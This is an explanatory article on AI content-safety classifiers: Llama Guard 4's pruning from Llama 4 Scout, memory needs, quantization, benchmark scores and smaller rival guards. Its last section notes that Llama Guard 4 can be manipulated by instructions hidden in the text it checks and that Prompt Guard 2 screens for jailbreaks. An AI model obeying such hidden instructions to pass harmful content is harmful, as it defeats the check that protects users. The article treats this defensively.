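In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) tested whether a guard needs to reason in writing about a picture before it judges, as GuardReasoner-VL's large lead might suggest. Na used ResponseGuard, a model with 2 billion parameters that gives a probability of harm without generating any text, and trained it on Liu and colleagues' data without the written reasoning.

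On responses, ResponseGuard had an overall F1 of 0.773, against 0.766 for the 3-billion-parameter version of GuardReasoner-VL. On prompts, GuardReasoner-VL scored higher, 0.787 against 0.759, mainly because of the items with images. When Na regenerated GuardReasoner-VL's reasoning for the same inputs, the verdict changed in only 2.5% of text cases and 7.8% of image cases. The two guards have different base models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, but any benefit for judging responses appears to be small.

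The difference in speed is much larger. On an Nvidia RTX A6000 graphics card, ResponseGuard took 67.6 milliseconds per verdict and the reasoning guard took 10.12 seconds, about 150 times as long. The reasoning guard generates about 238 tokens per verdict. An image adds 88 milliseconds to ResponseGuard's time, but the total is still short enough to go unnoticed in most conversations.

Na's scores for Llama Guard 3 Vision match those published by Liu and colleagues, so they are not a second test, and Na did not time the model. Vision also gives a label in a few tokens, without reasoning, so its speed should be much closer to ResponseGuard's than to GuardReasoner-VL's. The page for Meta's *llama-guard-3-11b-vision* on Replicate, a hosting service, estimates that predictions typically finish within 31 seconds and cost about $0.03 each. The time estimate probably includes starting the service,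 so it is a poor measure of the model's own speed.

ResponseGuard scored 0.716 on SPA-VL responses with less than a fifth of Vision's parameters. Skipping written reasoning therefore does not necessarily lead to a score as low as Vision's, and a larger model would not necessarily raise that score. However, ResponseGuard had the advantage of training on examples from SPA-VL, from which it could learn which content that dataset labels harmful.

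A guard this fast can also check an answer after every sentence while the chatbot is still writing. In Na's test, ResponseGuard stopped 95% of harmful answers before they were complete, but it interrupted 28.5% of harmless ones.

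## Llama Guard 4: one classifier for text and several images

Llama Guard 4 takes text alone or text with one or more images. In 2024, a developer whose chatbot handled both text and images needed two of Meta's classifiers, because Meta intended Llama Guard 3 Vision only for conversations with an image. Meta made Llama Guard 4 by cutting Llama 4 Scout from about 109 billion parameters to 12 billion.

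### From 109 billion parameters to 12 billion

Scout is a mixture-of-experts model. In an ordinary language model, every token passes through the same MLP in each layer. A mixture-of-experts layer has several MLPs, called experts, and a small network called a router chooses which to use for each token. This lets the model store a lot while doing little computation per token. All the experts must still be in memory, because the router may choose any of them for the next token. At two bytes per parameter, Scout takes up about 218 GB, which is large for a classifier that only has to output "safe" or "unsafe".

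Each layer of Scout has one shared expert, which processes every token, and sixteen routed experts, of which the router picks one. Apart from a scaling factor, the layer computes

output = shared expert(x) + chosen routed expert(x)

where x is the token's vector. Meta deleted the routed experts and the routers, according to its model card, reproduced in NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview*. That leaves

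output = shared expert(x)

and a dense model, in which every token uses the same weights.

The layer sizes in Hugging Face's *Llama4* documentation show where the parameters went. Scout has 48 layers and represents each token as 5,120 numbers. Each expert is 8,192 neurons wide and has three tables of weights, so it holds 3 × 5,120 × 8,192, or about 126 million, parameters.

| Part | Scout (billions) | Llama Guard 4 (billions) |
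|---|---|---|
| Attention | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Shared experts | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Routed experts | 96.6 | 0 |
| Token tables for input and output | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Vision encoder | about 1 | about 1 |
| Total | about 109 | about 12 |

The parameter count for the vision encoder, which turns images into vectors, is Scout's published total minus the other parts. The counts for those parts can be checked against another published figure, the 17 billion parameters that Scout uses for each token. Attention, the token tables, the shared experts and one routed expert per layer add up to 17.2 billion.

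Deleting the routed experts therefore removed 89% of the parameters from memory but only about a third of the computation per token. For the phone version of Llama Guard 3-1B, Meta had to measure which layers and neurons mattered least. Scout's routed experts were already separate components, so Meta could remove them without that step. The shared expert was the natural part to keep because it had processed every token in Scout's training.

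The cut was still drastic, because Scout's later layers had been trained to work with the sum of two experts' outputs and one of the two was now missing. Meta did no further pre-training, so the fine-tuning on safety data had to make up for the missing expert as well as teach the model its task. The model card gives no results for a 12-billion-parameter model built another way, so nobody outside Meta can tell how much this method reduced accuracy.

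### Fitting it on one graphics card

Llama Guard 4's 12 billion parameters take up 24 billion bytes at 16 bits each. At the release in April 2025, Hugging Face said that a single graphics card with 24 GB of memory was enough to run the model. Such a card usually holds 24 × 1,024³ bytes, or about 25.8 billion, which leaves less than 2 billion bytes for everything except the weights.

Images use some of that memory. Meta divides each picture into tiles of 336 by 336 pixels and adds a reduced copy of the whole picture as one more tile. With the patch sizes in Hugging Face's documentation, each tile becomes 144 tokens, so a picture of 672 by 672 pixels becomes five tiles, or 720 tokens. The model stores about 0.2 MB of intermediate results for each token it processes. Five such pictures would need about 0.7 GB, and the software needs memory too. Hugging Face's statement is plausible for short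 conversations, but a developer who expects many large images should plan for a card with more memory or a compressed model.

Red Hat AI has published a compressed version of the model. It rounded the trained weights to 4 bits, using 1,024 sample texts to limit the error, but left the vision encoder and output layer at 16 bits. Based on the parameter counts above, this version should take up roughly 11 GB.

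Red Hat AI compared the original and the 4-bit version on 39 public text datasets. Average F1 fell from 0.671 to 0.665 and average recall from 0.571 to 0.563. The largest drop in F1 was on a dataset of stereotypes, from 0.591 to 0.540. Many of the datasets contain only harmful items, so the averages are a poor measure of false alarms, but XSTest also has harmless prompts. Judging from the published scores, the original flagged 18 of the 250 harmless prompts and the 4-bit version about 15. The phone version of the 1B, by contrast, wrongly flagged more than twice as many XSTest prompts as the plain 1B. Meta had also pruned the phone version, which started from a much smaller model.

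None of these datasets includes images, but Red Hat AI compressed the layers that process image tokens after the vision encoder. A developer who needs image support would therefore have to test it separately.

### The training data

Meta fine-tuned the pruned model on the data it had used for Llama Guard 3-8B and Llama Guard 3 Vision. It added conversations with several images, mostly two to five, and more non-English text, some written by expert annotators and some translated. The final mix had about three text-only examples for every example with images.

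Meta tested Llama Guard 4 mostly on prompts with a few images, most often three, and warns that accuracy may differ with many more. As with Llama Guard 3 Vision, Meta's documentation says the model is not intended for images made with generative AI.

### Checking prompts or checking responses

Meta reports that in some internal tests, checking prompts prevented more violations than checking responses but also led to more refusals. It gives no figures for this finding.

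A hypothetical example shows where the extra refusals come from. Suppose a chatbot receives 100 harmful prompts and answers 20 of them harmfully and the other 80 safely. A prompt filter that catches 70% of harmful prompts blocks about 70, of which 14 would have led to a harmful answer. The chatbot would have answered the other 56 safely, some with a refusal and some with a helpful, harmless reply, and the user loses those replies. A response filter with the same recall blocks 14 harmful answers and lets the safe ones through, apart from false alarms.

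In this example both filters prevent the same number of violations. If prompt filtering prevented more in Meta's tests, the classifier must have recognised more dangerous exchanges from the question than from the answer. Chi and colleagues found the reverse for Llama Guard 3 Vision, which missed far more harmful prompts than harmful responses. The difference may come from text-only conversations, where no picture makes the question ambiguous. Meta notes that using both filters adds security.

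### Meta's results on a new test

The scores on the model card cover only response classification. Meta gives each result for Llama Guard 4 and the change from the older model, which is Llama Guard 3-8B for text and Llama Guard 3 Vision for images. Subtracting the changes gives the older models' scores, to within about 0.01. Each cell shows recall, FPR and F1.

| Test | Llama Guard 4 | Older model (implied) | Change in F1 |
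|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 0.69 / 0.11 / 0.61 | 0.65 / 0.14 / 0.53 | +0.08 |
| Seven other languages | 0.43 / 0.03 / 0.51 | 0.45 / 0.04 / 0.51 | 0 |
| One image | 0.41 / 0.09 / 0.38 | 0.31 / 0.09 / 0.30 | +0.08 |
| Several images | 0.61 / 0.09 / 0.52 | 0.41 / 0.10 / 0.35 | +0.17 |

Llama Guard 4 improved on English text and on images, but its recall fell slightly in languages other than English. It still missed 59% of harmful responses in conversations with one image and 57% in those languages.

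Llama Guard 4's gain of 0.17 on several images comes partly from having access to all of them. Llama Guard 3 Vision accepts only one image, so Meta gave it only the last one. The single-image row is a fairer comparison of how well the two models classify content. Like Llama Guard 4, Llama Guard 3 Vision scored higher on the several-image test than on the single-image one, even though it did not receive most of the images. The several-image conversations were probably easier to classify, perhaps because their text revealed more, so Llama Guard 4's higher score on them does not show that it handles several images better than one.

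The 8B model's English F1 of about 0.53 is far below its 0.939 from 2024. Microsoft's copy of the model's card labels the 2024 score as response classification too. Llama Guard 3 Vision's F1 on responses fell further, from 0.938 to about 0.30.

Meta must have used harder conversations in the new test, labelled them by a different standard, or both. A smaller share of harmful items would lower F1 but would not affect recall, and Vision's recall fell from 0.916 to about 0.31. Giving every hazard category equal weight would make weak categories count for more, but Vision's worst category in 2024 had an F1 of 0.698, so no weighting of the 2024 results could produce an F1 of 0.30.

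Llama Guard 4 does better than Vision on the same test. Its 0.38 can't be compared directly with Vision's 0.938 because the two scores come from different tests. The 2025 test is probably the better guide to performance on unfamiliar data, because outside testers' results for Vision on responses about images have been much closer to 0.30 than to 0.938.

### Outside tests with images

Wang and colleagues tested both of Meta's image-reading models and a dozen other guards, including NVIDIA's 4-billion-parameter Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, on public datasets. The table shows average F1. The two middle rows split the seven image tests into those that include a user's question and those that show only a picture.

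| Tests | Llama Guard 3 Vision | Llama Guard 4 | NVIDIA's 4B guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven image tests | 0.287 | 0.451 | 0.698 |
| Five tests of images with conversation | 0.401 | 0.542 | 0.792 |
| Two tests of images alone | 0.000 | 0.224 | 0.463 |
| Four text tests | 0.717 | 0.744 | 0.797 |

Image-only tests suit Llama Guard 4 as badly as they suit Vision, because Meta wrote its hazard categories for conversations. Meta says in its documentation that it did not design Llama Guard 4 for images alone. Excluding these tests is therefore fair, and it raises Llama Guard 4's average from 0.451 to 0.542.

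However, Llama Guard 4 trails NVIDIA's guard by about 0.25 either way. NVIDIA's model, which has a third as many parameters, also scored higher on each of the eleven tests.

The gap is much smaller on text, and most of it comes from one dataset, SafeRLHF, where Llama Guard 4 scored 0.439 and NVIDIA's guard scored 0.617. The two models were within 0.02 of each other on the other three datasets. Llama Guard 3-8B and Llama Guard 3 Vision also scored between 0.41 and 0.45 on SafeRLHF in an earlier test by Liu and colleagues. The three Llama Guard models have different architectures but nearly the same policy, so their similarly low scores suggest that the policy is the cause.

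Wang and colleagues also trained a small add-on to their own guard to predict Llama Guard 4's verdicts, and it was right in 90% of cases. Random mistakes would not be so predictable, so Llama Guard 4's unusual verdicts evidently reflect a fairly consistent standard that differs from other guards'. Such a standard can still consistently miss some kinds of harmful content.

Wang and colleagues are promoting a competing guard, and they tuned its decision thresholds on validation data. That affects their own model's lead more than the ranking of the others. They also used Llama Guard 4 as one of three judges to label their dataset, so its scores on the resulting benchmark (0.611 on requests and 0.743 on responses) may be too high. The averages in the table exclude that benchmark.

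Llama Guard 4 did better in *GuardTrace-VL*, a test of 2,000 items. Each item contains a question, a model's written reasoning and its answer, and most include a picture. Llama Guard 4's average F1 of 0.796 was the highest among existing guards that read images, ahead of GuardReasoner-VL 7B at 0.743 and Llama Guard 3 Vision at 0.733. GuardReasoner-VL judged slightly more items correctly (77.8% against 77.5%). Three of the four general models tested did better than any of these guards. GPT-5 had the highest F1 of the general models, at 0.889, and the benchmark's own 3-billion-parameter guard reached 0.931 after training on similar data.

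A high F1 is easier to get on this test than on Meta's. About 54% of the items count as harmful, so a program that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 0.70. Llama Guard 3 Vision scored barely above that, and Llama Guard 4's lead over it is more useful than either score. Llama Guard 4 judged pictures better than its predecessor in both outside tests and in Meta's own. Its rank against competitors varies across the tests, and Wang and colleagues' tests are the more recent and include the newer competitors.

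### Languages other than English

Meta's card shows no gain over the 8B model in other languages, and Llama Guard 4 scored slightly below it on the existing multilingual benchmarks that Zhao and colleagues used. The additional multilingual training data evidently did not make up for whatever else changed. Removing the routed experts may have contributed, since Scout was trained on 200 languages and may have stored some of what it learned about them in those experts. No published experiment tests this.

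### Smaller competitors in 2026

Several guards are now much smaller than Llama Guard 4 and, their developers say, at least as good. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 3 billion parameters that accepts text and images and runs on a 16 GB graphics card. Mistral reports that the model matches or beats open guards up to seven times its size on text and sets a new record on multimodal tests.

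Shieldstral has the developer write a yes-or-no question, such as whether the content promotes physical violence, instead of using a built-in list of hazards. The software compares the model's scores for "yes" and "no" to get a probability. Mistral trained the model on pairs of similar texts, only one of which breaks a policy, to teach it to apply rules it had not seen before. This should suit a developer whose policy differs from Meta's. But each question yields one score, so scoring 13 hazards separately would take 13 questions, whereas Llama Guard 4 lists all the violated categories in one run.

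The smallest version of Alibaba's text-only *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) has 0.6 billion parameters. Alibaba trained it by distillation from an 8-billion-parameter guard, much as Meta had trained the phone version of Llama Guard 3-1B. The first token gives the verdict and its probability, and the developer can let the model continue if they want an explanation and can accept the delay. Alibaba reports that the small version is competitive with much larger guards.

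These claims come from the products' own makers, who also chose the datasets. They are easier to believe because Wang and colleagues, who are competitors of NVIDIA, found that its 4-billion-parameter guard scored well ahead of Llama Guard 4.

### Meta's current range

In March 2026, Meta still described Llama Guard 4 in its documentation as its latest safeguard model, and Wang and colleagues still used it to represent Meta's guards that August. Meta presents it as a direct replacement for both Llama Guard 3-8B and Llama Guard 3 Vision, including in systems built on Llama 3 models. Meta still offers Llama Guard 3-1B for phones and other small devices.

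Alongside Llama Guard 4, Meta released two much smaller classifiers, Llama Prompt Guard 2, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. They screen for attempts to manipulate a model, such as jailbreaks, not for harmful content. Meta suggests using them partly to protect Llama Guard 4, which is also a language model and can be manipulated by instructions hidden in the text it checks.

Llama Guard 4 is a clear improvement on Llama Guard 3 Vision for a service that handles images. A text-only service in French or Hindi has less reason to switch from Llama Guard 3-8B, because it would need about 50% more memory and, according to Meta's own figures, gain no accuracy.
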